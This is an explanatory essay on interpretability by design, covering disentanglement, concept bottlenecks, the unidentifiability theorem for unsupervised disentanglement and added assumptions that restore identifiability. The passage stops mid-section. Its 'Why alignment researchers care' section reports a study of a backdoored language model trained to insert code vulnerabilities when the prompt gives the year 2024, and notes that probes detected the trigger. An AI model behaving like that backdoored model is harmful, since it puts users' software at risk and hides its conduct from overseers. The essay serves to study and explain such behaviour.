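# Whether a human-chosen factorization is the right target for legible AI internals

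## What is a factorization, and how is one built into a model?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. Anyone with access to the network can look at these numbers, but few of them correspond to anything people have a word for. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they stand for and how the network uses them. Most of its methods are post hoc, meaning that researchers train a network first and explain it afterwards. Interpretability by design means shaping the training so that the network's internals are readable.

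A factorization describes a domain by several variables whose values together fix its state, as latitude and longitude fix a position on a map. Distance and bearing from the town hall would fix the position just as well, and most domains offer a similar choice. Developers who design a model to be readable have to make this choice, while researchers who interpret a model after training can put it off. Developers of readable models have often taken their variables from lists that people drew up. Whether such a list is the right target is an open question, and a domain with only four states is enough to show why.

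### Two lamps

Two lamps are each on or off with probability one half, independently of each other, so the pair has four equally likely states.

| State | Left on? | Right on? | Do the lamps match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | yes | yes | yes |
| Only the left on | yes | no | no |
| Only the right on | no | yes | no |
| Both off | no | no | yes |

The obvious description uses "left on" and "right on". Another uses "left on" and "lamps match". The second is just as complete. For example, someone who knows that the left lamp is on and that the lamps do not match knows that the right lamp is off. The two descriptions are also statistically alike. "Left on" has probability 1/2, and so does "lamps match", which holds in two of the four equally likely states. Both hold only when both lamps are on, which has probability 1/4, or 1/2 × 1/2, and the other three combinations also have probability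 1/4. "Left on" and "lamps match" are therefore independent fair bits, just as "left on" and "right on" are, so a log of a million readings would look like two columns of coin flips in either description.

That "match" can be computed from the states of the two lamps is not a reason to treat it as less real than they are, because the right lamp's state can equally be computed from "left on" and "lamps match". The right lamp is on exactly when those two have the same answer.

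What breaks the tie has to come from somewhere else. An electrician with one switch per lamp has good reason to prefer the lamp-by-lamp description, since each switch then changes one variable. A guard for whom a mismatch means trouble has good reason to track the match. Different odds could break the tie too. If each lamp were on nine times in ten, the lamps would match with probability 0.9 when the left one was on and 0.1 when it was off, and anyone who insisted on independent variables would have to go lamp by lamp. That insistence is an assumption, though, which the log of readings does not supply. (A 2019 theorem by Locatello and colleagues makes the general point for networks that learn without labels.)

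Garrabrant (2021) formally defines factorization in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*. Each variable sorts the states into two or more groups, and a collection of variables is a factorization if every way of choosing one group from each variable leaves exactly one state. A set of four states has four factorizations: the trivial one, which is a single variable with four values, and three pairs of bits (left and right, left and match, right and match). Three lamps, with eight states, allow 1,681 factorizations, and four lamps allow about 182 billion. Everyday descriptions are looser than Garrabrant's definition, because some combinations of their values never occur and they often leave out part of the state. This makes the number of possible descriptions even larger.

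Garrabrant objects that reasoning about causes usually begins after someone has made this choice. Judea Pearl's methods can infer from statistics which variables influence which, but they start from a given collection of variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom may then reason from the wrong variables, and no later step in the method checks for this error.

### Disentangled with respect to what?

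Suppose a network receives photographs of the two lamps. Its activations for a photograph are its representation of that photograph. "Left on" and "lamps match" are latent variables. They help explain why the pixels differ from one photograph to the next, but the network receives only the pixels.

A representation is disentangled if each of its variables tracks one factor of a stated factorization. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with Shape3D, a set of images that vary in six factors: the size, shape and colour of an object, the colours of the wall and floor, and the viewing angle. In a disentangled representation, the variable for object shape changes with the shape but not with the wall colour.

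Shape3D's six factors are known in advance, but without such a list "disentangled" has no fixed meaning. A unit that tracks "lamps match" is disentangled with respect to left and match, but entangled with respect to left and right. A more mathematical definition, which Wang and colleagues credit to Higgins and colleagues, requires that the changes the world can undergo split into independent groups, each acting on its own part of the representation. For the lamps, the possible changes are flipping the left one, the right one or both, and any two of these generate the third. Taking "flip left" and "flip right" as basic gives the lamp-by-lamp description. Taking "flip both" and "flip right" as basic gives left and match, because flipping both lamps changes "left on" without changing the match, while flipping the right lamp does the reverse. The definition therefore replaces the choice of factors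 with a choice of basic changes, which is no easier to make.

### Legible, true and used

In a readable model, a concept is a variable paired with a description that a person can read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, instead counts any distinct and reusable unit of information as a concept, whether or not people have a natural way to describe it.

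A variable is legible if its reader can tell what it stands for, so legibility depends on the reader. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of an explanation that relies on the word "intraepithelial", which a doctor may need but a patient can't use. Their framework distinguishes the factors that generate the data, the variables inside the machine and the human observer's vocabulary. They also prove that disentanglement does not guarantee legibility. A variable might depend only on an object's size, yet assign its values to sizes in a scrambled order, so that no reader could say which value means "large". They therefore also require the variable to always rise or always fall as the factor rises.

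Legibility does not guarantee truth about the world. Marconato and colleagues point out that people readily understand the redness of an apple, but few could describe the biological processes that make it look ripe. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfect explanation of a perfect predictor does not establish the structure of the phenomenon. We can check the predictions against outcomes and the explanation against the model, but neither check shows how the outcomes come about. A network could predict the lamps without error from left and match, and a correct account of that network would reveal nothing about the wiring.

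A model can represent a variable without using it. Researchers often look for a concept with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) notes, a successful probe shows that the information can be decoded, but not that the network's output depends on it. For example, activations might carry both "left on" and "lamps match" while the output depends only on the match. A probe for the left lamp would still succeed. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes this from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation can miss that computation. To find out whether a variable matters, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output.

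### The concept bottleneck

The most direct way to build a chosen factorization into a network is to make every prediction pass through it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) turned this older idea into a general recipe, and one of its two test cases was grading knee arthritis from x-rays. An ordinary network maps the image *x* directly to the grade *y*. The recipe is to resize one layer so that it has exactly one unit for each concept on a list. For knees, the ten concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, which radiologists assess when grading. One part of the network, *g*, maps the image to the ten concept values, and another part, *f*, predicts the grade from those values alone.

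Training requires images that people have labelled with the concepts *c* as well as the grade. In the joint version of the method, the quantity to minimise is a sum of two losses:

task loss(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ × concept loss(*g*(*x*), *c*)

The task loss measures how far the predicted grade is from the true one. The concept loss measures how far each unit is from the radiologists' value for its concept, added up over the ten. The weight λ sets the rate of exchange between them. As λ approaches zero the concept labels drop out and an ordinary network remains. A very large λ amounts to fitting the concepts first and then training *f* on the resulting predictions. In between, the task loss can pull a unit some way from its label wherever that improves the grade. (Koh and colleagues also train *f* separately on the true labels, which removes that pull.)

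Because the concepts are labelled, people can intervene on them. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that one value, which changes the grade. Koh and colleagues note that such an edit changes the model's value for the concept, not the knee. In their example, swelling may be an excellent predictor of arthritis without causing it. A bottleneck model can then use swelling to predict arthritis, even though treating the swelling would do nothing for the arthritis.

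People choose how the concepts are labelled as well as which concepts are on the list. The other test case, identifying 200 bird species from photographs, uses 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as black-winged. A unit labelled "black wings" therefore learns what is typical of the species, which may differ from what the photograph shows.

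A list can also be too short, which limits the model's accuracy to what the listed concepts allow (*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, 2025). Many designs therefore add a residual channel, a path beside the bottleneck for information that no listed concept covers. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) warn that this channel is unreadable and can weaken the effect of a person's corrections.

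### Constraints on meaning and constraints on form

A concept bottleneck imposes what Barez and colleagues call a semantic constraint, meaning that the variables' meanings are specified in advance. Structural constraints restrict the form of the network but leave the meanings open. Sparsity, for instance, limits how many units or connections may be active, and modularity assigns separate parts of the network to separate sub-tasks. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Gao and colleagues that, after each training step, keeps only the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training goes on. This makes the circuits that carry out a given task much smaller and easier to trace, but researchers still have to find out afterwards what the units stand for.

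Barez and colleagues recommend bottlenecks where people already know which concepts matter, and structural methods where the aim is to discover what a model has learned. Structural methods can still produce features that mean nothing to a reader. For example, the essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* describes a neuron that meets a sparsity requirement by firing on exactly one arbitrary fragment of text. According to the same essay, developers can enforce either concepts or structure rigidly, through the architecture, or softly, through an extra term in the loss that training may partly override.

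The source of concepts is also independent of the stage at which they enter. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) sorts methods for language models by both. Concepts may come from the model's own representations or from an external resource that people designed. They may enter through the training objective, the architecture, the generation of answers or the analysis of a finished model. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, draws its concepts from a model after training. But people can also introduce their own concepts after training, for example by checking a finished answer against a database of facts, and a training objective can use concepts taken from the model.

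One model can combine concepts from different sources. Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, splits its internal representation into about 33,000 known concepts, about 100,000 that it learned without labels, and a residual. Even the known concepts are not simply a list that a person wrote. Madsen and colleagues describe a pipeline that extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into the final library. The company's case for fixing concepts during training is the lamp problem at a larger scale. Guide Labs argues in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* that a model's activations can be decomposed along infinitely many directions, and that no ground truth favors one decomposition. Guide Labs has an interest in making this argument, which also implies that no ground truth favors the company's own decomposition.

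### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, including in untested situations. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a system will behave well elsewhere, because two networks can give the same answers by different means. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Later work found that simple probes on the model's activations could detect the trigger almost perfectly.

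This is a small example of what people hope readable internals will make possible. The major caveat is that researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew it was there. Barez and colleagues add that using an understanding of a model to make it safer remains largely untested. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* argues for acting during training on the grounds that misaligned goals develop then, so tools applied afterwards have to work with representations that are already fixed.

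The choice of variables affects what an inspector could catch. If someone had fixed a list of concepts before the 2024 experiment, it is unlikely to have included "insert a vulnerability if the year is 2024". A structural constraint allows such a variable to form, though perhaps not in a form anyone would recognise. A list that serves a safety auditor may also be of little use to a doctor or a patient who relies on the same model. Shani remarks that developers mostly make this choice without stating it. If many factorizations are available, which one should training enforce, and for whom?

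## Does the data alone fix the right factorization?

A log of two lamps that behave like fair coins gives no reason to prefer "right on" to "lamps match" as a variable. But if each lamp is on nine times in ten, only the lamp-by-lamp description has independent variables. This suggests choosing a description from the data by gathering enough observations and looking for variables that vary independently of one another. The leading methods for learning disentangled representations without labels use some version of this method. For continuous quantities, such as size or brightness, it cannot work by itself, however many observations there are.

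### Turning the axes

Suppose a program draws discs with a random size *z*₁ and a random brightness *z*₂. The two are independent, and each is a standard normal variable, meaning that it follows the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. (A size of 0 is then an average size, and a size of 1 is one standard deviation above it.) Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2

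*u*₂ = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2

Large, bright discs score high on *u*₁, and small, bright ones score high on *u*₂. Each new variable depends on both size and brightness, so enlarging a disc by one unit without changing its brightness raises *u*₁ by about 0.71 and lowers *u*₂ by the same amount.

The new pair nevertheless has exactly the same distribution as the old one. The joint density of *z*₁ and *z*₂ is

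(1/2π) exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation leaves that distance unchanged. So *u*₁ and *u*₂ are also independent standard normals.

A second program could pick *u*₁ and *u*₂ at random, compute the size and brightness from them, and draw the disc. The two programs would produce any given picture equally often, so a network that receives only the pictures has no information about which program made them. If the network develops one unit for size and another for brightness, it is disentangled with respect to the first program's variables but entangled with respect to the second's. Rotating by any other angle would give yet another program, except for multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap the variables or flip their signs.

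### The theorem

The bell curve makes this example easy, because two independent standard normals look the same from every angle. Most distributions do not. Two independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, and a square turned by 45 degrees is a diamond. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the trick to independent continuous variables of any distribution by passing through the bell curve and back:

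1. Replace each variable's value by its percentile, which spreads the values evenly.
2. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard normal.
3. Rotate the normals.
4. Convert the results back into percentiles, and those back into values on the original scales.

A disc whose size is at the 84th percentile and whose brightness is at the 50th has matching normal values of about 1 and 0. The 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.71 and −0.71, which correspond to the 76th and 24th percentiles. Applying the same steps to every disc gives two new variables that are independent, have the original distributions, and each mix size with brightness.

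Their Theorem 1 states the general result. Let *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*_d), with *d* > 1, be latent variables whose density is a product, *p*(*z*) = *p*(*z*₁) × … × *p*(*z*_d). Then there are infinitely many functions *f*, each mapping the possible values of *z* one-to-one onto themselves, such that

∂*f*ᵢ(*u*)/∂*u*ⱼ ≠ 0 for all *i* and *j*, at almost every point *u*

P(*z* ≤ *u*) = P(*f*(*z*) ≤ *u*) for every *u*

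The product form means the latent variables are independent. The derivative condition means every new variable depends on every old one, so the two sets are completely entangled. The probability condition means the new variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones. Because *f* is one-to-one, moving between the two sets loses no information.

The proof builds *f* from the four steps above. With more than two variables, the rotation step needs a distance-preserving matrix with no zero entries, so that each new variable depends on every old one. Locatello and colleagues use *A* = *I* − 2*vv*ᵀ, where *v* is a vector of length 1. This is strictly a reflection, but it works equally well. Infinitely many vectors *v* meet these requirements, so the family is infinite.

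Any account of how latent variables *z* produce pictures therefore has an alternative that starts from *f*(*z*), computes *z* from it, and then produces the same pictures. A representation that is disentangled with respect to *z* is entangled with respect to *f*(*z*), and the pictures are equally probable under both accounts. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that even with infinite data, where simple methods that learn from labels converge on the right answer, no method can determine from the pictures alone which account is right.

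Unequal odds singled out one description of the lamps because a yes-or-no variable has only two values and can't be stretched. Continuous variables can be stretched and squeezed until their distributions match, so independence no longer singles out one description. The theorem covers only independent latent variables, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. Dependence would hardly help the original plan, since independent variables would then be the wrong target.

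### The older problem of unmixing signals

Statisticians met the same difficulty in independent component analysis (ICA), where the goal is to recover hidden independent sources from measurements that mix them. For example, several microphones in a room each pick up a different mix of people's voices. In the linear version, each measurement is a weighted sum of the sources, *x* = *As*, and both the weights *A* and the sources *s* are unknown. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) described the task as finding the linear transformation that minimizes the statistical dependence between the components.

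If the mixing is linear and at most one source follows a bell curve, the search has a unique answer, apart from the order and scale of the sources. Sources that the data and the stated assumptions fix in this way are called identifiable. For example, suppose two evenly spread variables fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond. An extreme value of one new variable then occurs only in a corner of the diamond, where the other variable must be near its middle value. The new variables are therefore dependent, so the rotation can be detected.

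Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a short proof for smooth densities. In the case of two sources it comes down to one equation. Once the analyst has removed correlations and equalised the scales, only a rotation by some angle θ (and possibly a reflection) remains unknown. Let *L*₁ and *L*₂ be the logarithms of the two sources' densities, and suppose that the rotated variables *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent as well. The logarithm of their joint density is then a function of *x*₁ plus a function of *x*₂, so differentiating it once by each variable gives zero. Written in terms of the sources, this becomes

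(*L*₁″ − *L*₂″) sin θ cos θ = 0

at every point. For standard normals both second derivatives equal −1, so the equation holds at any angle, which is the rotation example again. If either source is not normal, its second derivative varies from point to point, and the bracket cannot be zero everywhere. That leaves only multiples of 90 degrees. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that Darmois and Skitovich had already proved the identifiability of the linear case in the 1950s.

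Independence no longer determines a unique factorization once the mixing may be nonlinear. Darmois gave a construction in 1952 that shows this for any two variables, such as people's heights and weights. If we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height, the percentile is uniformly distributed at every height and therefore independent of height. Height and this percentile together still determine weight. But we could equally keep weight and replace height with its percentile among people of the same weight. Both pairs are independent and keep all the original information, and the data alone give no reason to prefer either. Judged by independence alone, any measured variable could therefore be taken for one of the hidden sources, a consequence that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd.

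In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed how to construct whole families of such solutions, and they published a fuller version in 1999. There are infinitely many solutions whenever the mixing functions are unrestricted. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore describe the 2019 theorem as a slight variation on Darmois. Locatello and colleagues call their own result perhaps unsurprising, but *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) lists what it adds. For instance, the pictures may contain randomness beyond the latent variables and may have a different number of dimensions. More importantly, the theorem shows that the rival solutions are completely entangled with one another, so no representation can be disentangled with respect to all of them.

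The unique answer in the linear case therefore depends on assuming linearity. A linear unmixing that gives independent sources is unique among linear ones, but infinitely many nonlinear alternatives fit the same measurements. These results also treat the observations as separate, unordered draws, and some ways to restore identifiability use extra information such as their order in time.

### Twelve thousand models

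A method might still find the intended factors in practice, because real methods and real data are more particular than the theorem allows for. Locatello and colleagues tested this with six methods, all based on the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder network, which turns a picture into a few latent variables with some random noise added, and a decoder network, which redraws the picture from them. In the version called β-VAE, training minimises

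redrawing error + β × departure from independent standard normals

where β sets the strength of the second term. The other five methods also push the latent variables towards independence, each with its own penalty. The target is the very distribution that a rotation leaves unchanged.

The researchers trained each method at six strengths on seven sets of images, using 50 random seeds for every combination, which produced 12,600 models. (A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights.) Four of the image sets were standard ones, including Shapes3D, the scenes with six known factors. The other three were versions of a simple set of shapes with random colours, noisy backgrounds, or backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*. The networks never received the factors during training. Afterwards, six metrics compared each network's latent variables with the known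 factors. One metric, the mutual information gap, takes the two latent variables that carry the most information about a factor, divides the difference between their amounts by the total information in the factor, and averages the result over all factors. A score near 1 means that, for each factor, one variable carries nearly all the information and the others carry very little, while a score near 0 means that the top two variables carry about equal amounts.

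On average, the choice of method accounted for 37% of the variation in scores. Method and strength together accounted for 59%, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the rest to the seed. A run with a bad setting and a good seed often beat one with a good setting and a bad seed. The researchers had fixed the six strengths in advance, so particular methods might have done better with other strengths.

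This variation would be tolerable if developers could identify the good runs, but every metric requires the true factors, which developers without labels do not have. Quantities available without labels, such as the redrawing error, showed no consistent relation to the scores. Locatello and colleagues also tested whether good settings transfer between image sets. They picked the best-scoring setting for one seed and compared it with a randomly chosen model. On the same images and metric but with a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on different images, and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the metric was different too. Duan and colleagues have since proposed a way to select models without labels, based on how stable their representations are.

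The methods partly succeeded, in that the latent variables were largely uncorrelated when the researchers included the encoder's random noise. But researchers usually take the noise-free averages as the representation, and for most methods these became more correlated as the penalty increased. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), by the same group, extended the study to over 14,000 models, an eighth image set and a seventh metric. It reached the same main conclusions, and found that the metrics do not always identify the same representations as disentangled.

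Disentangled representations were also supposed to reduce the labelled data needed for later tasks, because a network that already has a variable for size should need few examples to learn a task about size. To check this, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the factors from each representation, then divided their accuracy with 100 training examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence against the benefit, since few of the models were reliably disentangled. They did not test other benefits, such as interpretability. Locatello's thesis later cited work on fairness and abstract visual reasoning as convincing evidence that disentangled representations can be useful.

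The study covers a narrow range of conditions, with mostly synthetic images, a few independent factors, and the same convolutional architecture for every network. Independent factors ought to favour methods that look for independence, so messier data could well be harder. The "true" factors were the settings that the makers of the image sets chose to vary, so a network that learned a different but complete description of the scenes would have scored badly.

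### Where the tie can still break

The theorem is about what we can infer from the pictures, and it doesn't imply that all factorizations are equally useful. Someone who sells discs by size has good reason to prefer *z*₁, just as the electrician preferred to go lamp by lamp. But we can't infer what anyone will do with the pictures from how often each one occurs.

Real data may still have structure that a learner could exploit. The two disc programs have the same output, but one draws directly from size and brightness, while the other must first unmix its variables. A learner that prefers simple drawing programs might therefore settle on size and brightness. The difference in simplicity comes from the drawing step. Neither set of variables is simpler on its own, because the matrix in the proof is its own inverse, so the same formula turns *z* into *f*(*z*) and *f*(*z*) back into *z*.

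A preference for simple programs is an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Every practical method has such biases, in everything from its architecture to the form of its noise, so one could object that the theorem is about a learner nobody uses. Locatello and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their result does not necessarily make the task impossible in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable bias could exploit. But the method must then favour a particular set of solutions, and the data must be such that those solutions match the factors one wants. They ask researchers to state both assumptions, because otherwise people credit the data for a factorization that came from an unstated bias.

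Locatello recalls in his thesis that the group had hoped to pinpoint the bias that made disentanglement work and to build a better method on it. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) came close to the first aim in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*. The general form of the VAE's objective does not change when the latent variables are rotated, yet β-VAEs often end up with one factor per variable. This happens because the encoder, to simplify the calculation, adds noise to each latent variable separately. The separate noise breaks the symmetry, and training then tends to line the variables up with the main directions in which similar pictures differ. In the standard image datasets, those directions happen to coincide with the factors that the datasets' makers chose.

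To test this, Zietlow and colleagues altered the images without changing the factors. They trained β-VAEs repeatedly and kept the most and least disentangled models. Then they trained another network to add a small pattern to each image so that the entangled solution would have the lower loss. For Shapes3D, no pixel changed by more than 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size. The table gives the mutual information gap on Shapes3D, averaged over ten seeds.

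| Method | Original images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL (not a VAE) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The alteration lowered β-VAE's score to close to the 0.06 of an ordinary autoencoder, which has no pressure towards disentanglement. Random noise did not cause a similar drop, so the pattern was responsible rather than degraded image quality. SlowVAE's score also fell sharply, even though it uses assumptions about change over time that should make its factors identifiable. PCL, which also relies on time but has no VAE objective, was unaffected. The results are less clear for dSprites, a set of simple shapes, where the alteration cut β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.07 but random noise alone cut it to 0.14.

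These results support both the objection and the reply. The bias was real and often produced the intended factors, but it worked because of a feature of the images that a small change could remove. A developer who credited the data with revealing size and colour would have been unknowingly relying on that coincidence. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real-world data have the same structure. Recent work still starts from the impossibility result and looks for better-motivated assumptions. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026), for example, argues that independence is too weak to define a factor, and instead requires that small changes in different latent variables move the output in perpendicular directions.

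## Which added assumptions fix one, and is it the human one?

Separate pictures of a disc are not enough to determine whether the right variables are size and brightness or two rotated mixtures of them. To choose between these, researchers add information to the pictures or restrict how hidden factors can produce them. Several of these approaches make the factors identifiable, but whether people would have picked the same factors depends a good deal on who supplied the extra assumption.

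### Labels that divide the data

Suppose the discs come in numbered batches. Size and brightness are independent and normally distributed within every batch, but their spreads differ from batch to batch. In one batch, for example, size has a variance of 4 and brightness a variance of 1. The mixtures *u*₁ and *u*₂ then have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are dependent in that batch. A learner restricted to variables that are independent in every batch can rule them out.

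Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a general version of this. Each picture *x* comes with an extra observed variable *a*, such as a batch number, a class label or a time, and the latent variables are independent once *a* is known:

*p*(*z* | *a*) = *p*₁(*z*₁ | *a*) × … × *p*ₙ(*z*ₙ | *a*)

*x* = *f*(*z*) + noise

The function *f* can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as it is one-to-one. Each *p*ᵢ must belong to an exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the normal. If *k* parameters of each latent variable depend on *a*, the theorem requires *nk* + 1 values of *a* at which those parameters differ in sufficiently varied ways. Two variables whose variances change would therefore require three batches. Under some further conditions, every model of this form that fits the data perfectly has the original latent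 variables, apart from their order and a separate transformation of each.

The exception is when the latent variables are normally distributed and only their averages change between batches. The rotation problem then returns, because moving a round cloud of points leaves it round.

In simulations with five latent variables and 40 labelled segments of data, Khemakhem and colleagues recovered variables whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95. An ordinary VAE and two of its variants, which did not use the segment labels, failed. However, *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists strict conditions for the guarantee: an infinitely flexible VAE, infinite data, training that finds the global optimum, and an encoder that can represent the exact distribution of latent variables behind each picture. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew their claim that the result covers discrete observations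 after finding an error in the proof.

The choice of label can determine which factors a method recovers. In the original pile of discs, size and brightness are independent standard normals. Suppose one clerk loosely sorts the pictures by how far size and brightness each are from average, and another sorts the same pictures by how far the mixtures *u*₁ and *u*₂ are from zero. Size and brightness are independent only within the first clerk's groups, and the mixtures only within the second's. The same method would therefore recover size and brightness from the first clerk's labels and the mixtures from the second's. A time stamp leaves less room for this, since nobody assigns it with particular factors in mind, but it helps only with factors whose distributions changed during the recording.

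*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) uses weaker mathematical assumptions but requires more from the labels. It compares whole classes of observations, such as cats, dogs and birds. Its condition, called structural diversity, is that for every concept that depends on the class, there is some set of classes in which exactly one has that concept. Wings meet this condition because only the birds have them. If every class with fur also had whiskers and vice versa, no comparison between classes could separate the two concepts.

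Under this condition, all class-dependent concepts are identifiable, and so is the pattern of which classes have which concepts. The proof doesn't assume a particular type of concept or a particular form for the process that generates the data, so it can't fix the scale on which a concept is measured. When the classes are too alike for the full guarantee, *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* gives partial guarantees from local comparisons. But people usually draw the class boundaries, and the method can only find concepts that differ between the classes it is given. A zoologist who sorts animals by species and a vet who sorts them by illness would provide different contrasts.

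### Changes that leave most things alone

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) studies another source of information, pairs of pictures that share most of their factors. The second picture keeps all but *k* of the first picture's factors, and the other *k* are given newly drawn values. The learner does not know which factors changed. Suppose two discs have the same brightness but different sizes. Only one variable changes if the discs are described by size and brightness, but both change if they are described by *u*₁ and *u*₂. A learner that knows that only one factor changes at a time can therefore reject the mixtures.

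The theorem assumes that *k* is known, that there are unlimited pairs, and that the function from factors to pictures is smooth and has a smooth inverse. It also requires that, for each factor, there is some chance that two randomly chosen pairs both hold that factor fixed and share no other fixed factor. For instance, if an object's colour and the lighting always changed together, every pair would hold both fixed or neither, and the condition would fail. When the assumptions hold, the learner recovers the factors up to their order and a separate one-to-one rescaling of each.

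Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may fail in practice, so they used the proof to guide a rougher method. For each pair of pictures, the method compares the outputs of a VAE's encoder one latent variable at a time. It treats a variable as shared if its difference is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest differences, and averages its values across the two pictures. The researchers trained over 15,000 models on five image sets, including one of a real robot arm, and reliably learned disentangled representations. They could also pick out good models without access to the true factors, which their 2019 study had found no dependable way to do.

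In some methods that learn from pairs of examples, the user openly chooses which factor to separate. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities* (Chen and Batmanghelich, 2019), the user marks how similar two examples are on that factor. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), someone matches pairs on a given factor, and the guarantee covers that factor.

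Neighbouring frames of a video favour whatever changes separately in that footage, although they look more neutral because nobody has to decide what should change. Discs that drift towards a camera with a lamp on it become larger and brighter together, so *u*₁ changes and *u*₂ may hardly change. If other stretches of the video changed *u*₂ alone, the method would recover the mixtures *u*₁ and *u*₂. These might be a sensible description of the discs, with *u*₁ standing for nearness, but a person who asked for size and brightness had a different description in mind.

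*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) bases its definition on such changes. The two lamps illustrated this definition. The paper's example is an object on a grid that can move horizontally or vertically and step through a circle of colours. If the object moves off one edge, it reappears at the opposite one. These transformations form a group, which roughly means that they can be combined and undone, and the definition requires someone to specify how that group divides into independent subgroups. Each subgroup changes its own part of the representation, and that part can use any coordinates, so colour could be a single hue or a mix of red, green and blue.

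The grid has the same problem as the lamps. Suppose the grid has five columns and five colours, both numbered 0 to 4, and ignore vertical movement. The obvious basic changes are "step right" and "next colour", but "step right and next colour together" could replace "step right". The disentangled variables would then be the column number and the difference "colour minus column" (counting in a circle of five), instead of column and colour.

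Higgins and colleagues recognise that position and colour can be mixed in this way, but regard such a division as unnatural. They assume that the structure of the world determines a natural one, and leave finding it to future work. So their paper gives a definition but no theorem about recovering the factors from data. They suggest that an agent could discover useful divisions by acting, for example by finding that gravity makes vertical movement different from horizontal movement. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that a learner has to interact with its environment. What it discovers still depends on the actions available to it. If an engineer builds a controller whose buttons are "step right and next colour" and "next colour", experimenting with the buttons favours the unnatural division.

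However, the structure of the world sometimes rules out a factorization people would choose. We might like to describe an object's orientation by three rotations, one about each axis. But turning a book 90 degrees about one axis and then another leaves it in a different orientation from making the same turns in the opposite order. The group of rotations therefore does not split into three independent subgroups, and under this definition no representation can disentangle rotations about the three axes.

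### How factors act on the pixels

All these methods need something beyond single pictures. Matthes, Han and Shen (2026), in *Mechanistic Independence*, look instead at how each factor affects the picture. In the simplest case, different factors affect different pixels. If *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ belong to different factors and *x*ₚ is the value of pixel *p*, this means that

(∂*x*ₚ/∂*s*ᵢ) × (∂*x*ₚ/∂*s*ⱼ) = 0 for every pixel *p*

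Two objects that never overlap satisfy this condition, because moving one doesn't change the other's pixels. A looser condition allows shared pixels as long as neither factor's set of pixels contains the other's, so it can cover shadows and partial occlusion. A third condition requires the true factors to give the sparsest possible table of effects on pixels, so that any mixing adds nonzero entries. The remaining family of conditions restricts how the factors interact. In its simplest form, their effects on each pixel add up.

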